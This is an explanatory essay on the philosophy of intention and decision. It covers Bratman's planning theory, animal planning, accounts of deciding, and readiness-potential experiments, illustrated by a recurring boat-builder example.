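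Bratman (1987) gave the best-known answer, the *planning theory of intention*. On this theory, intentions are parts of larger, incomplete plans, and much of their role is to organise what the agent thinks about before the time for action. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman asks why we form intentions about the future at all, when we could decide what to do at the time. One reason is that we often have little time to think when the moment to act arrives. The other is that we have to coordinate our actions with other people's and with our own at other times.

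### The boat-builder's week

On Monday she decides to bend the first two planks on Thursday. She has to steam the oak until it softens and then clamp it in place quickly before it stiffens, so she will need a helper, but she doesn't yet know who. Her plan is *partial*, meaning that she has settled what to do and left much of the how for later. This is sensible because circumstances may change by Thursday in ways she can't foresee.

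If she intends to bend planks on Thursday and still has no helper by Tuesday, she has a problem to solve. Merely wanting to bend them would not oblige her to think about helpers, just as wanting to see Venice doesn't oblige anyone to look up trains. Intending to bend them does oblige her, under the norm of *means-end coherence*, which requires planners to fill in their plans with as much detail as they believe they need at the time. She can meet this norm without a helper on Monday, but not at nine on Thursday, when the steam box is hot.

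Two people could help the boat-builder. Her friend from the timber yard is free on Thursday afternoon, but she has promised to drive a neighbour to hospital then, so she drops that option without weighing its merits. Her sister can come in the morning. The boat-builder's existing plans have filtered the options she considers, in keeping with the norm of *consistency*, which requires that she be able to carry out all her plans together if her beliefs are true. In Bratman's own example, he plans to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening and needs to get to the airport. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he is meeting an old friend then, so he weighs speed and convenience against cost only for the cab and the bus.

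A partial plan is easier to keep consistent with one's other plans. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, point out that a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash. It needn't conflict with a plan to buy the book that leaves the method of payment open, since one could pay by card.

Once her sister has agreed, the boat-builder can take it for granted that she will be in the shed on Thursday morning, and tell the man who delivers the glue to come then. This works only if she doesn't keep changing her mind. *Stability* is the norm that planners should not readily reopen questions they have settled.

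How firmly she should hold to her intention depends on what she learns. If the steam box splits on Wednesday, she has to reconsider, because she can't rationally intend to do what she believes she can't do. If she hears that Thursday will be dry, she has another reason to do what she already intended to do. If she is invited to go sailing on Thursday morning, it is harder to say whether she should reconsider.

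Suppose she would choose sailing if she compared it with bending planks. To compare them, she would have to find out whether her sister and the glue could both come on Friday, and she might lose an evening's work doing so. If she would lose more by reconsidering than she would gain by sailing, she does better not to reconsider. It can therefore be reasonable for her to spend Thursday morning bending planks, even though she would reasonably have gone sailing if she had reconsidered. Bratman treats this result as central to the idea that an intention is a commitment.

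But she would apparently have to think about the invitation to learn that it wasn't worth thinking about. Bratman replies that people rarely deliberate about whether to deliberate. They rely on habits of noticing some things and ignoring others, and these habits are reasonable if they serve the person's desires well enough in the long run. Steady habits also help with coordination. Her sister is more willing to give up a morning for someone who keeps appointments, and the boat-builder is more willing to give up a summer's wages if she trusts herself to still be building in the autumn.

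Davidson seems to have thought that intentions constrain us less than this. He compared an intention to an interim report on what looks desirable given what one now knows, and saw no general reason to act on an intention if one's view of the situation turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks the comparison is misleading because it leaves out the disadvantages of reconsidering.

But Bratman doesn't want planners to be stubborn either. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle raises the question of how stable intentions should be. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon and are capable of doing so. The toxin would make you ill but wouldn't kill you. You get the money in the morning and keep it whether or not you drink. Edward McClennen argued that someone with a firm policy of carrying out plans could form the intention, collect the money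 and then drink.

Bratman disagrees. By the afternoon, drinking would obviously bring nothing except sickness, and he holds that people must reconsider when they can plainly see that they would do better to, unless they have some reason to distrust their own judgement. Similarly, if a doctor tells the boat-builder that oak dust is ruining her lungs, she shouldn't go on sawing for the sake of being steadfast. (Bratman suggests that someone designing an artificial planner could be less scrupulous and simply install whichever habits work best overall, which might include drinking the toxin.)

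Some philosophers doubt that consistency and coherence are requirements of rationality. If the boat-builder plans to be in two places on Thursday morning, she will fail to be in one of them, but it is less clear that the inconsistency is a fault in itself. Niko Kolodny calls what such norms demand "psychic tidiness". Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, grants that the usefulness of being a planner does not fully explain why the norms have force in each particular case. He adds that they track what it takes for a planner to govern herself. This is somewhat plausible, because someone who intends both to be in the shed and to be at sea hasn't taken a stand on what to do with her morning.

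### Building a planner in stages

The philosopher Paul Grice had a method for working out what a mental ability is for. *Creature construction approach to philosophical psychology, after Grice (1974)* explains that we imagine a sequence of increasingly complex creatures and compare them with actual ones. If we also ask what problems each creature faces, we can see what the next ability would do for it.

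In *Valuing and the Will*, Bratman uses this method to get from a creature moved by its strongest desire to one that plans. The fox would come before this sequence, because even Bratman's simplest creature has desires and beliefs. If that creature wanted a boat, it would work on one until it wanted something else more. It would also act on desires it would give up after a moment's thought, such as a desire to sail round the cape when it knows it gets seasick.

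A more reflective creature considers its desires in light of its beliefs, which would help it avoid some unpleasant outcomes. But reflection takes time, and this creature has to reflect again on each occasion. If it were building a boat, it would have to work out every morning whether the boat was worth the trouble. Others couldn't rely on it to do something on Thursday either, because on Monday it has no way of settling what it will do on Thursday.

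A planning creature solves both problems by thinking on Monday, when it has time, and sticking to its decision. Planning also gives it some protection against temptation. On a hot afternoon, the boat-builder may want to swim more than she wants to work, even after thinking it over. One swim hardly matters, but a creature that followed its considered desires every afternoon might have no boat by the end of the second summer. A planner can keep working by not reconsidering the decision.

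Bratman also discusses agents that plan how to treat their own desires. In *Segmented Agency*, Millgram (2013) explains that a *policy* is an open-ended plan for situations of a certain kind, and that a *self-governing policy* manages one's other plans and desires. In one of Millgram's examples, a hiring committee decides in advance to give great weight to a candidate's research area and none to rank. The boat-builder might similarly resolve to give no weight to her wish for a bigger boat than her brother's. Such policies address the problem that a creature can plan very efficiently to satisfy a desire it would rather not have.

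### Whether a creature needs these additions

A creature that could think instantly and without effort would have less use for plans. Bratman and colleagues accept that an idealised agent with no limits on its reasoning might work out the best thing to do at every instant. It could even coordinate with others to some extent, by predicting on Monday what it would find best on Thursday and telling them.

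Prediction fails when two options are equally good. Suppose Thursday and Friday would suit this creature equally well. It can't predict from its desires and beliefs which day it will choose, but its sister has to know when to come. Millgram mentions a similar choice between two highways to San Francisco, where you just have to form an intention and follow through on it.

Someone who thinks intentions unnecessary could reply that the creature could just say "Thursday" to its sister at random, and her coming on Thursday would then give it a reason to prefer that day. This is a good reply where a first step changes which option is best, and it would cover many of the choices an unlimited reasoner faces. It doesn't help a creature that has to keep to an arbitrary choice before anything else depends on that choice. If the creature stores the choice and lets it control what it does later, it has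 something very like an intention.

Real creatures can't work everything out from scratch each time, so they have a stronger reason to plan, but only if they have something to plan for. The fox has no appointments or two-year projects. If it needs to avoid dithering between food and water, a second threshold will do, as it did for Rohlfshagen and Bryson's simulated agents. Such a threshold keeps an agent at what it is already doing, but doesn't make it look for a helper on Tuesday or turn down a sailing trip that would clash with Thursday's work.

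The case for lifelong self-governing policies is weaker than the case for plans. Millgram argues that human beings specialise deeply in one thing and then in another, and that this fits badly with Bratman's picture of an agent unified by its policies. If the boat-builder later trains as a nurse, she may have to learn to care about things she had a policy of ignoring, though she would still need to plan her week.

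### Reducing intentions to desires and beliefs

Davidson at first denied that intentions are separate states. On this view, if someone raises an arm to signal for a cab, their intention consists in the right relation between the movement and the desire and belief behind it. Bratman calls this a "glue theory" because it adds nothing to the desire, the belief and the action except what holds them together.

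An intention for next summer is harder to explain in this way, because there is no action yet to connect with the desire and belief. The natural extension, which Bratman traces to Robert Audi, treats the intention as a complex of desires and beliefs. On a simple version, the boat-builder intends to launch her boat if she wants to launch it more than any alternative and believes she will.

But she could have met both conditions on the afternoon before she decided. She may already have wanted the boat more than the travel, and known herself well enough to expect that she would end up building it. A defender could require that the belief come from her deciding and not from evidence about what she is like. That handles the example, but such a belief looks a lot like an intention.

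The reduction still has supporters. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu 2013) defends the view that intentions are desire-belief pairs against critics who say it leaves out basic facts about intention. A supporter can point out that strong desires often do what Bratman says intentions do. Someone who badly wants a boat will think about boats at odd moments, and may lose interest in holidays, without having decided anything.

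Strong desires don't do these things reliably. Asarnow stresses that a desire may last for months or lead someone to think about means, but it needn't. Desires also don't have to be consistent with one another. The boat-builder could reasonably want to spend the same savings on a boat and on travel, but it would have been irrational for her to intend both when she knew she could afford only one.

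In *Towards a dynamic theory of intentions*, Pacherie (2006) argues that simple accounts in terms of desire and belief explain at best how an action starts, not how the agent guides it to the end.

### Carruthers on why intentions persist

A different argument against the reduction comes from psychology. In *Explaining our Actions* (2025), Peter Carruthers argues that cognitive science already uses a notion of intention that doesn't reduce to other states. In *The Will*, his summary of that part of the book, he says that neuroscientists often study intentions as *prospective memory*, memory for what one is going to do.

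On Carruthers's account, an intention is a "cold" state, with no feeling of its own. The boat-builder's intention to renew the insurance on her shed may be a good example, since people don't long to renew insurance. This raises the question of how a state with no feeling can keep her to her plan when someone invites her to go sailing.

Carruthers thinks that other motives and feelings help people carry out their intentions. When people recall an intention, they may also value being steadfast or strong-willed, which makes them want to carry it out. Progress towards a goal also feels good, and obstacles feel bad. So if a boat-builder who intends to bend some planks notices that going sailing would prevent this, the thought of sailing becomes a little less pleasant, and she is less inclined to dwell on it.

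An active intention also directs attention and memory searches. Carruthers describes a student who means to study for a test but would like to play a video game. The intention draws the student's attention to the test and to the question of where the textbook is. Attention works partly by suppressing whatever competes with its target, so thoughts of the game weaken. Similarly, each motor plan that becomes active suppresses the others.

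In the simulations by Marshall and colleagues, thirst and hunger also suppressed each other, so suppression alone isn't distinctive of intentions. The student's intention is distinctive because it can stay inactive all day, without any feeling, and then start this process when the student remembers it.

A desire to be steadfast can help the boat-builder keep to her plan, but she has to have settled on the planks already, because the desire doesn't determine what she should be steadfast about. So although a supporter of the reduction might welcome Carruthers's explanation because so much of it depends on feelings and desires, this desire can't take the place of her earlier decision.

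Carruthers also holds that intentions have no strength of their own, although a person can be better or worse at carrying them out. This ability grows through adolescence as the prefrontal cortex matures, and a sleepless night weakens it. Much of what we call willpower is managing one's situation, so the student might do better to put the game in a cupboard than to try to resist it.

### Intentions for now and intentions for later

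On Monday, a boat-builder intends to bend a plank on Thursday. On Thursday, she intends to push the plank down now. Pacherie calls the first intention *future-directed* and the second *present-directed*. On her account, a future-directed intention ends deliberation about whether to do something, prompts thinking about how, and helps coordinate the agent's activities. A present-directed intention starts, sustains and guides the action, and monitors its effects.

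An intention formed in advance often leads to a more specific one when the person acts. In Pacherie's example, someone intends to go to the hairdresser without knowing where they will be when the time comes. On the day, this becomes an intention to take this bus, get off at that stop and push open this door. People also watch for side effects while they act. If you meant to surprise a friend by being on time for once, you might give up if you found that you would have to speed through crowded streets.

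Pacherie adds *motor intentions*, which control the fine details of movement on a timescale too short for conscious thought. A tennis player returning a serve, for example, has little time for slower forms of control.

An animal might have intentions about what it is doing now without having any about what it will do later. If a cat is settled on catching a bird, even for a minute, it has an intention in the sense used here. It may have woken up with no plans for the afternoon, so it need not be a planning agent.

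On Pacherie's stricter account, present-directed intentions deal with what the agent consciously perceives and conceptualises, so a cat without concepts would have motor intentions at most. How much this excludes depends on what we count as a concept. If Hurley is right that an animal can have reasons within limited areas, it might understand birds and hedges well enough to guide a hunt without being able to think about a particular future day.

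### Asarnow's creatures

In *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, Asarnow uses Grice's method to find out how much agents can do without intentions about the future. Asarnow thinks that small children, many animals and adults with certain neurological conditions are probably agents of this kind. The test is whether such agents can act together, which Bratman explains by people's interlocking plans. Two strangers walking side by side down Fifth Avenue, each keeping a polite distance, may look just like two friends on a walk, but only the friends are walking together.

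Asarnow's simplest creature has beliefs about what others are doing but cares what they do only insofar as it affects the outcome. Two such creatures could walk in parallel, like the strangers. If each also wants the other to walk, a desire Asarnow calls a "taste for sociality", they may begin to help each other. One might coax the other along or clear something out of its way.

Creatures that also have beliefs and desires about each other's minds can do better still. Each can want the other to walk because the other wants to, which rules out forcing the other to come along. Each can want to respond to what the other does and wants, and to avoid doing anything incompatible with what the other most desires. Each may also know that the other has these desires. Asarnow argues that if these desires do last and the creatures act on them, they are walking together as much as two planners who met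 by chance and went the same way for a few blocks.

Desires can change at any moment, and a creature that wandered off halfway down the avenue wouldn't be irrational. A walk based on desires might therefore seem too precarious to count, but Asarnow replies that planners also let each other down and can still go for walks. Asarnow also describes a steadier creature, which has *volitions*, roughly Pacherie's present-directed intentions. Volitions result from decisions, lead to action more reliably than desires do, and last for a short time. A creature can be irrational for having the wrong volitions, given its desires and beliefs.

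None of these creatures can plan together, so they can't organise a party or run a business. Asarnow doesn't think this disqualifies them, since friends who meet by chance can enjoy walking six blocks together without a plan.

This seems right about short episodes, although it helps that Asarnow considers cases in which the desires stay the same. Two creatures with volitions could carry an oak plank across a yard together, but they couldn't agree on Monday to bend it on Thursday. If Asarnow is right about volitions, they would also make decisions, but only about what to do now or very soon. A creature can therefore make decisions without being a planning agent.

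### Whether only humans plan

According to Asarnow, Bratman has given squirrels, dogs and cats as examples of agents that don't plan. But Kaufmann (2026), in *Evolutionarily primitive social entities*, observes that Bratman has not ruled out that some animals could have intentions for the future. The usual argument for limiting such intentions to humans is that planners must be able to reason from their intentions and beliefs, that this reasoning requires concepts, and that only creatures with language have concepts.

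In *Animal Mental Action*, Kaufmann (2015) rejects the first step, arguing that chimpanzees could have "non-immediate intentions" with *nonconceptual content*, which a creature can have in mind without possessing the concepts we would use to describe it. For example, a chimpanzee might anticipate driving a monkey towards another chimpanzee without having the concept of an ambush.

One difficulty is how such a creature could keep its plans consistent. Pacherie holds that intentions about future actions must have conceptual content because they have to fit with the agent's beliefs and other intentions. But some kinds of consistency may be easy to check. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent could filter its options just by checking whether they overlap in time and place with what it already intends. An ape might do something like this with a rough sense of where it will be and when,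 without putting anything into words. Kaufmann and Viera (2024), in *Temporal cognition in apes*, argue that apes represent and reason about time.

Kaufmann's main evidence comes from studies by Christophe Boesch and others of chimpanzees hunting red colobus monkeys in the Taï Forest of Ivory Coast. Up to four chimpanzees take part. A driver forces the monkey in one direction through the canopy, a blocker stops it from turning aside, a chaser climbs after it and an ambusher cuts off its escape. Chimpanzees begin learning to hunt this way at about eight to ten years old and take about twenty years to master it. Those who do more of the work and take more risks get more of the meat. Kaufmann argues that each hunter has an individual intention that fits with the others', as in Bratman's account of people acting together.

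Henrike Moll and Michael Tomasello think that each chimpanzee is simply pursuing the monkey in its own way, given what the others are doing. Kaufmann replies that the division of labour is too well coordinated for that. Even if Kaufmann is right, the hunt may not require intentions about what to do later. The chimpanzees take their roles according to where they are when they locate the monkey, and Boesch compares them to footballers reacting to the state of play. Kaufmann also says that a hunting team exists only while it hunts. Asarnow's creatures, which have only desires and volitions, might therefore be able to hunt this way.

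A chimpanzee that chose its place in the hunt the evening before, and kept away from a fig tree in the morning to be there, would be much better evidence of an intention. But hunts may not be the best source of such evidence. *Chimpanzees fail to plan in an exchange task (2008)* found that chimpanzees planned when they needed a tool later, but not when they needed something to exchange. It concluded that they plan only when the future benefit depends on their own behaviour alone. If so, an ape that keeps a hook overnight is more likely to be planning than one that relies on three others to help it catch a monkey.

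## What it is to decide

Even if an ape that keeps a hook overnight intends to use it in the morning, it may never have decided to. It might have seen the hook, thought of the juice and intended to get it from then on. For more than two thousand years, philosophers have disagreed about whether animals decide, partly because they have disagreed about what deciding is.

### Aristotle, Aquinas and Hobbes on choice

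In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle counts an action as voluntary if it starts in the agent and the agent knows the particular circumstances. Someone blown along by the wind does not act voluntarily. Aristotle holds that animals and children act voluntarily but do not choose. He thinks adults also often act voluntarily without choosing, as when they act on the spur of the moment.

Aristotle defines choice as a deliberate desire for something in our power. We can wish for immortality, or for a particular athlete to win, but we can't choose either. Deliberation starts from an end and works backwards until it reaches something the agent can do. A boat-builder needs planks for her boat, oak for the planks and a timber yard for the oak, so she rings the timber yard. If a step turns out to be impossible, for instance because it requires money she can't get, she gives up that line of thought.

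On this account, acting from need doesn't rule out choice. Sailors in a storm throw their cargo overboard to save their lives. Nobody would do this for its own sake, but Aristotle says it is more like a voluntary action than an involuntary one, because it is worth choosing at the time. The sailors need to lighten the ship, but they can still deliberate about which crates to throw.

Aristotle assumes here that animals don't choose, whereas Aquinas argues for it in *Summa Theologiae*. Choosing means taking one thing in preference to another, so it requires an appetite that isn't already fixed on one of them. The human will is fixed only on the good in general, so a person can pursue different particular goods, but nature fixes an animal's appetite on one particular thing. A sheep that eats one grass and refuses another is therefore not choosing, just as fire does not choose to rise.

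Aquinas considers a hound that follows a stag to a crossroads. It sniffs at one road and then at another, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. It seems to have reasoned that the stag must have gone that way. Aquinas replies that clocks and arrows move in an orderly way only because a rational being set them in motion, and that God similarly gave animals their orderly natures. As evidence that animals don't reason or choose, he says that all animals of one kind act alike.

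That evidence is poor, because Fabre's digger wasps behaved differently in different colonies and the jays in the three-room experiment each stored their own favourite food. Aquinas could say instead that each animal's appetite is fixed on one thing at any given moment. This is true of the imaginary fox, whose drives and perceptions leave it only one thing to do. It is less obviously true of real mice that are about equally hungry and thirsty and switch unpredictably between food and water, although switching at random is not the same as choosing.

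A better reply is that even if the hound works out which way the stag went, it has answered a question of fact. It may never have had a question about what to do, since it was following the stag all along. Holton, in *The Act of Choice*, distinguishes deciding *that* something is so from deciding *to* do something. An animal could be very good at the first without ever doing the second.

Thomas Hobbes thought that animals deliberate and have wills. In the sixth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he describes how appetites, aversions, hopes and fears about the same thing can follow one another in the mind. He calls the whole series "deliberation", and it continues until the creature acts or comes to think the thing impossible. He defines the will as the last appetite or aversion before the act. Medieval philosophers had defined it as a rational appetite, but Hobbes objects that nobody could then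 act voluntarily against reason.

On this view, O'Brien's cat deliberates when it is drawn to the pigeon and then frightened by the dog, and its fear is its will to retreat. In another passage, which Holton quotes, Hobbes compared a person to a pair of scales. The things we want or fear are the weights, and the will is the way the scales tip.

Hobbes's account of deliberation has trouble with decisions about the future. If deliberation ends only when someone acts or gives up, then a boat-builder who decides in March to build and launch a boat will still be deliberating when she pushes it down the slipway. Hobbes accepts something close to this when he says that a man who once had a will to do something but didn't do it properly had only an inclination. But in March the boat-builder stopped wondering whether to build the boat, and she has acted differently ever since. An account of deciding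 should explain what changed when she decided.

### Intentions nobody decided on

In *Deciding*, Alfred Mele (2003) holds that to decide is to actively form an intention, a mental action that takes only a moment. Deliberation can take weeks, but it isn't part of the decision. Mele thinks people deliberate because they are uncertain what to do, so the definition of a decision used here requires that the question be unsettled.

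People also acquire intentions without forming them in this way. Someone who unlocks their office door every morning intends to unlock it. If the key sticks, they will try again or look for a spare. But the question of whether to unlock it doesn't arise, so they have nothing to decide. If they smelled gas in the corridor, they might have to decide whether to unlock the door.

Even deliberation doesn't always lead to a decision. Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, points out that someone may deliberate, judge that one option is best, and passively acquire an intention to take it because they have no opposing motive. If the boat-builder compares two timber yards and finds that one sells the same oak for less, she may intend to go there without doing anything further to make up her mind.

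So an intention doesn't require a decision. If a cat can be settled on catching a bird at all, it could become settled on this when it sees the bird, much as the office worker becomes settled on unlocking the door. Cats could therefore have intentions even if Aristotle is right that they don't choose.

### Why we need to decide

Holton raises a dilemma about what decisions are for. If a judgement about what is best automatically produces an intention, there is nothing left for a decision to do. If it doesn't, deciding looks like a liability, because it gives people a chance to go against their own judgement.

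He answers that we often have no such judgement. Working out which option is best takes a lot of time and information, and we usually have to act before we finish. On the evening the boat-builder was choosing between the boat and travel, both looked good. One may have been better, but she couldn't tell which, and a place in the shed was only available that week. She could stop deliberating only by deciding. Ginet, reviewing Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, says that people also decide without a judgement about what is best when they are indifferent between the options or think the options can't be compared.

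Holton argues that the agent can't decide by consulting her own preferences, because she can't find her ranking of the options. She could accept any option that is good enough, but often more than one is, so she would still have to choose among them.

A more general objection is that if deciding is something we do, we must first decide to decide, and before that decide to do that, and so on forever. This would follow only if every act required a decision, which Holton denies. Someone who unlocks a door by routine, for example, acts without deciding to. People do sometimes decide to decide, as when the boat-builder resolves on Friday to make up her mind by Sunday, but they usually decide without first deciding to, so the regress doesn't start.

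Holton also thinks that when we do judge an option to be best, the judgement often comes after the choice. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed people four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. Shepherd reports in *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding* that people favoured the pair on the right by almost four to one, but never mentioned its position when they explained why. Holton suspects that they tended to choose whatever was on the right, and then inferred that it must be the best.

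The position of the stockings was irrelevant, but choices made without a judgement can also respond to relevant features. Firefighters and neonatal nurses often choose well without knowing how. In Holton's example, a nurse decides to call a doctor because of a pattern in the baby's colouring that the nurse hasn't consciously noticed. Holton doubts that the nurse unconsciously believes that calling a doctor is best, because the nurse would probably still tend to call after learning that this colouring was harmless in this baby.

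A fox might also be unable to tell which of two burrows is better. But as long as it digs straight away, it only needs something to break the tie, such as a race between two responses like the one Kacelnik proposes for starlings. So Holton's argument shows that any creature with limited information has a use for some way of going beyond its judgements, but it doesn't show that every such creature has a use for decisions. The boat-builder needs a decision because she has to settle the matter in March and rely on the result until the boat is finished.

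### Whether deciding is something we do

Most philosophers who write about deciding agree with Mele that decisions are actions. Shepherd raises a problem for this view with an example from basketball. Near the end of a game in 1987, Magic Johnson had an open shot, but he was a bit far from the basket and there were six seconds left, so he decided not to take it. Four seconds later he moved closer and took a hook shot. His intention to take a hook shot could guide his movements, because it specified what a successful shot would look like. But before he decided whether to shoot, he could only intend to decide what to do, and that intention didn't favour either option. So it is unclear how he could have controlled what he decided.

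An intention to do whatever is best wouldn't solve the problem, because someone can have that intention without knowing what is best. Deliberating can also change what people want. Someone who pictures an option vividly may notice an attraction to it that they had missed, or find that it disgusts them. Hugh McCann has suggested that people who decide intend to decide exactly as they do, but Shepherd replies that this doesn't explain how they control which intention they form.

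Shepherd thinks deciding is like improvising. In an example from Randolph Clarke, Sue is dancing to the Grateful Dead and swivels her hips. She didn't plan the swivel, but it is intentional. Her intention to dance, her practised movements and her attention to the music together produce it. People who deliberate also have practised moves, such as imagining an outcome or comparing two options. Forming an intention is another such move, which they make when something they are attending to indicates that it is time to settle on a plan. The plan they have in mind then becomes the content of the intention. This explains how people can stop deliberating when they run out of time.

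If seeing that it is time to settle on a plan is enough to produce the intention, it is hard to see what is left for the person to do. Galen Strawson holds that most decisions are reflexes, though rational ones, and Wayne Wu is open to the view that they are the automatic end of a longer action. Shepherd replies that Strawson already accepts that people act when they deliberate, for example by dragging their minds back to a problem. Strawson would need a special reason to deny that the last step is also an action.

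In *Mental actions*, Carruthers discusses experiments in which people watch moving dots and press one key if most are moving right and another if most are moving left. Neural activity representing each option builds up, and the person decides when the activity for one option reaches a set level. Carruthers argues that the decision is passive because reaching this level takes no significant time and nobody controls it.

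This argument seems hasty. Crossing a finishing line takes no time either, but runners control whether and when they cross it by running. The experiment may also be a poor model of deciding what to do. The experimenter has already told people which key goes with which direction, so they only have to judge which way the dots are moving. Like the hound, they may only be deciding that something is so. A reader of Carruthers's post similarly asks whether other decisions use the same mechanism.

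*Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (2026) defends the opposite view, partly by arguing that committing to a choice involves neural processes like those involved in moving. This is fairly weak evidence, because the brain could use similar processes for things we do and things that merely happen in us.

Who is right matters little to the question of whether animals decide. If Carruthers is right, we should call a decision an event rather than an act, but settling an open question about what to do would still differ from acquiring an intention without facing such a question.

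### Picking and choosing

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing an option for a reason from *picking* one without a reason to prefer it to the others. Shoppers pick when they take one of several identical tins of soup from a shelf. Buridan's ass starves because it can take an option only when it has a reason to prefer it.

The nurse who calls a doctor without judging what is best isn't picking, because the choice responds to the baby's condition. The boat-builder who can't tell whether a boat would be better than travel isn't picking either, because she has reasons for both and doesn't regard them as interchangeable.

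Some picks are also decisions. Shepherd describes a person who sees two equally good options, is briefly uncertain, realises that it doesn't matter which they choose, and settles on the one they are attending to. If the boat-builder picks Thursday over an equally good Friday for her sister's visit, she forms an intention. When she takes one of two identical nails from a box, she may reach for it without forming an intention to take that nail.

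Picks can be easy to influence. In a 1992 experiment that Shepherd discusses, people heard a click from a device that could send magnetic pulses into the brain, then moved whichever index finger they liked. When the pulse was aimed at movement areas, people who moved within 200 milliseconds used the finger opposite the stimulated side 80% of the time. Those who took longer showed no bias. People were unaware of any influence. Carruthers cited this as evidence that we can be wrong about having consciously decided. Shepherd replies that the pulse only made people more likely to use one finger, and may have tipped those who were already close to moving it.

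### Brain activity before decisions

The best-known research on the timing of decisions also used picking. In 1983, Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to make a simple movement whenever they liked and to report when they had decided to move. A slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain, the *readiness potential*, began before the time they reported. Many people concluded that the brain decides unconsciously and that the experience of deciding comes too late to matter. But Libet's participants had no reason to move at one moment instead of another.

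In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues tested whether the readiness potential also comes before decisions that people have reasons to care about. They tested 20 people and analysed the data from 18. The participants first rated how much they would like to support each of 50 charities and campaigning organisations with a $1,000 donation. They then saw pairs of these causes and pressed a key with their left or right hand as soon as they had decided.

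In half of the 360 trials, the person chose which organisation would get $1,000. In the other half, each organisation would get $500 whichever key the person pressed. A lottery determined which donations the researchers would make. In both kinds of trial, half the pairs were easy, with ratings at least four points apart, and half were hard, with ratings one point apart. Occasional memory tests encouraged people to read the names even when their choice made no difference.

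| What the key press determined | Difference in ratings | Average time to press | Presses for the higher-rated organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who got $1,000 | Large | 2.13 s | 99% |
| Who got $1,000 | Small | 2.52 s | 83% |
| Nothing | Large | 0.98 s | 54% |
| Nothing | Small | 1.00 s | 49% |

People took longer over a consequential choice when the organisations were closer in value to them. When the choice had no consequences, they pressed quickly and almost at random. Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential before these arbitrary presses, but could not reliably detect one before the consequential presses. Of the 18 people, 14 had a significant build-up in the last second before arbitrary presses, and 5 had one before consequential presses. The difference remained when the researchers compared each person's faster consequential choices with their slower arbitrary ones,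 so the extra time probably doesn't explain it.

Showing that the readiness potential was entirely absent is harder. The researchers calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypothesis of an effect with how well they fit the hypothesis of no effect. By convention, a value below one third is evidence of no effect. Their first values for consequential choices were 0.47 and 0.97, which are inconclusive. When they measured the signal against a different period, they got 0.332, just below the threshold. A separate test for a slope in the signal gave clearer values of 0.09 and 0.31.

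To explain the difference, Maoz and colleagues extended a model by Aaron Schurger and others. In Schurger's model, neural activity fluctuates randomly, and a person moves when the activity crosses a threshold. If researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them, the average will rise towards the threshold, even though nobody had decided anything when the rise began. On this model, the readiness potential would largely be a result of looking only at the moments before a movement.

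In the extended model, two running totals, one for each key, race to a threshold of 0.3. Each total has a constant upward push and leaks in proportion to its size, so without random noise it would level off at the push divided by the leak rate. For an easy choice between donations, the preferred option's total would level off at 0.23/0.52, or about 0.44, and the other's at 0.06/0.52, or about 0.12, so only the preferred option would reach the threshold. For an easy pair with nothing at stake, the totals would level off at about 0.45 and 0.40. Both are above the threshold, so either option could win, and the noise is also nearly three times as large as in the donation choice.

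The model places these two races in different parts of the brain, and the electrode mainly records from the part that breaks ties. When people choose for a reason, the other race triggers the movement, and the electrode records the tie-breaking activity at whatever level it happens to have reached, so the average is almost flat. This flat average fits the results, but it follows partly from the researchers' assumption that the tie-breaking activity has no threshold in consequential trials. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (2023) also notes that the evidence for random fluctuations is so far only indirect.

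Later research makes the main result less secure. *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition* (Pech, Caspar and colleagues, 2025), whose researchers included Maoz, tested 50 people and found a difference in the opposite direction. Participants squeezed a grip in one hand or the other to choose between options that could earn them money, or between options worth nothing. The readiness potential was stronger before the rewarded choices, although two of the four main comparisons were inconclusive. Making the rewarded choices harder did not clearly change the readiness potential.

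The two experiments differed in several ways. Pech and colleagues made people wait at least a second before responding, and their participants earned money for themselves instead of for charity. Pech and colleagues also describe three earlier studies that found no significant difference between arbitrary and more meaningful decisions, but these studies could easily have missed a real difference. One compared a 192-metre bungee jump with a one-metre jump and had only two participants.

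Therefore, neither the presence nor the absence of a readiness potential reliably shows whether someone has decided. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) interrupted people to ask whether they were aware of preparing to move. The early build-up before the question was unrelated to their answers, and the researchers concluded that it does not mark the start of a conscious intention.

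These experiments also provide little evidence about intentions that last. Maoz and colleagues asked people to press a key as soon as they had decided, so nobody had to remember a decision and act on it later. They model even a reasoned choice between charities as a race, as Kacelnik does a starling's choice between keys. So if a starling chooses by a race, that doesn't by itself show that it isn't deciding. We also need to know whether the race determines anything the starling does after its next peck.

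### How to recognise a decision

If we can't yet tell from brain activity whether a creature is deciding, we have to look at what it does. Three signs are useful: the creature has an open question about what to do, considers more than one option, and reaches a settled result that persists.

A creature with an open question should try to answer it, for example by looking again at each option or waiting for more information, and then stop once it has settled the matter. Hesitation alone is weak evidence of an open question, since a simple race between two totals also takes longer when both rise slowly. Dithering between food and water isn't evidence of one either.

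Considering several options requires more than having them within reach. Shepherd borrows two requirements for deliberation from Elisabeth Camp. A creature must be able to combine its representations into new thoughts, and to call them up when nothing in its surroundings prompts it. An animal that could think only about what it was perceiving might be good at combining representations but rarely get to do so. A deliberating creature must also search for something that meets its needs, goals or promises, because combining thoughts at random would only be daydreaming. In Shepherd's example, a man who has promised his wife to stop buying whole milk deliberates badly if he forgets the promise when choosing between whole and skimmed.

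O'Brien's cat doesn't show this sign, because it never sees that it has more than one option. An experimenter could look for the sign in a real animal by letting the animal inspect two routes to food, hiding both, and then making one less attractive without showing the routes again. If the animal changed its choice, it would probably have been comparing routes it could no longer see.

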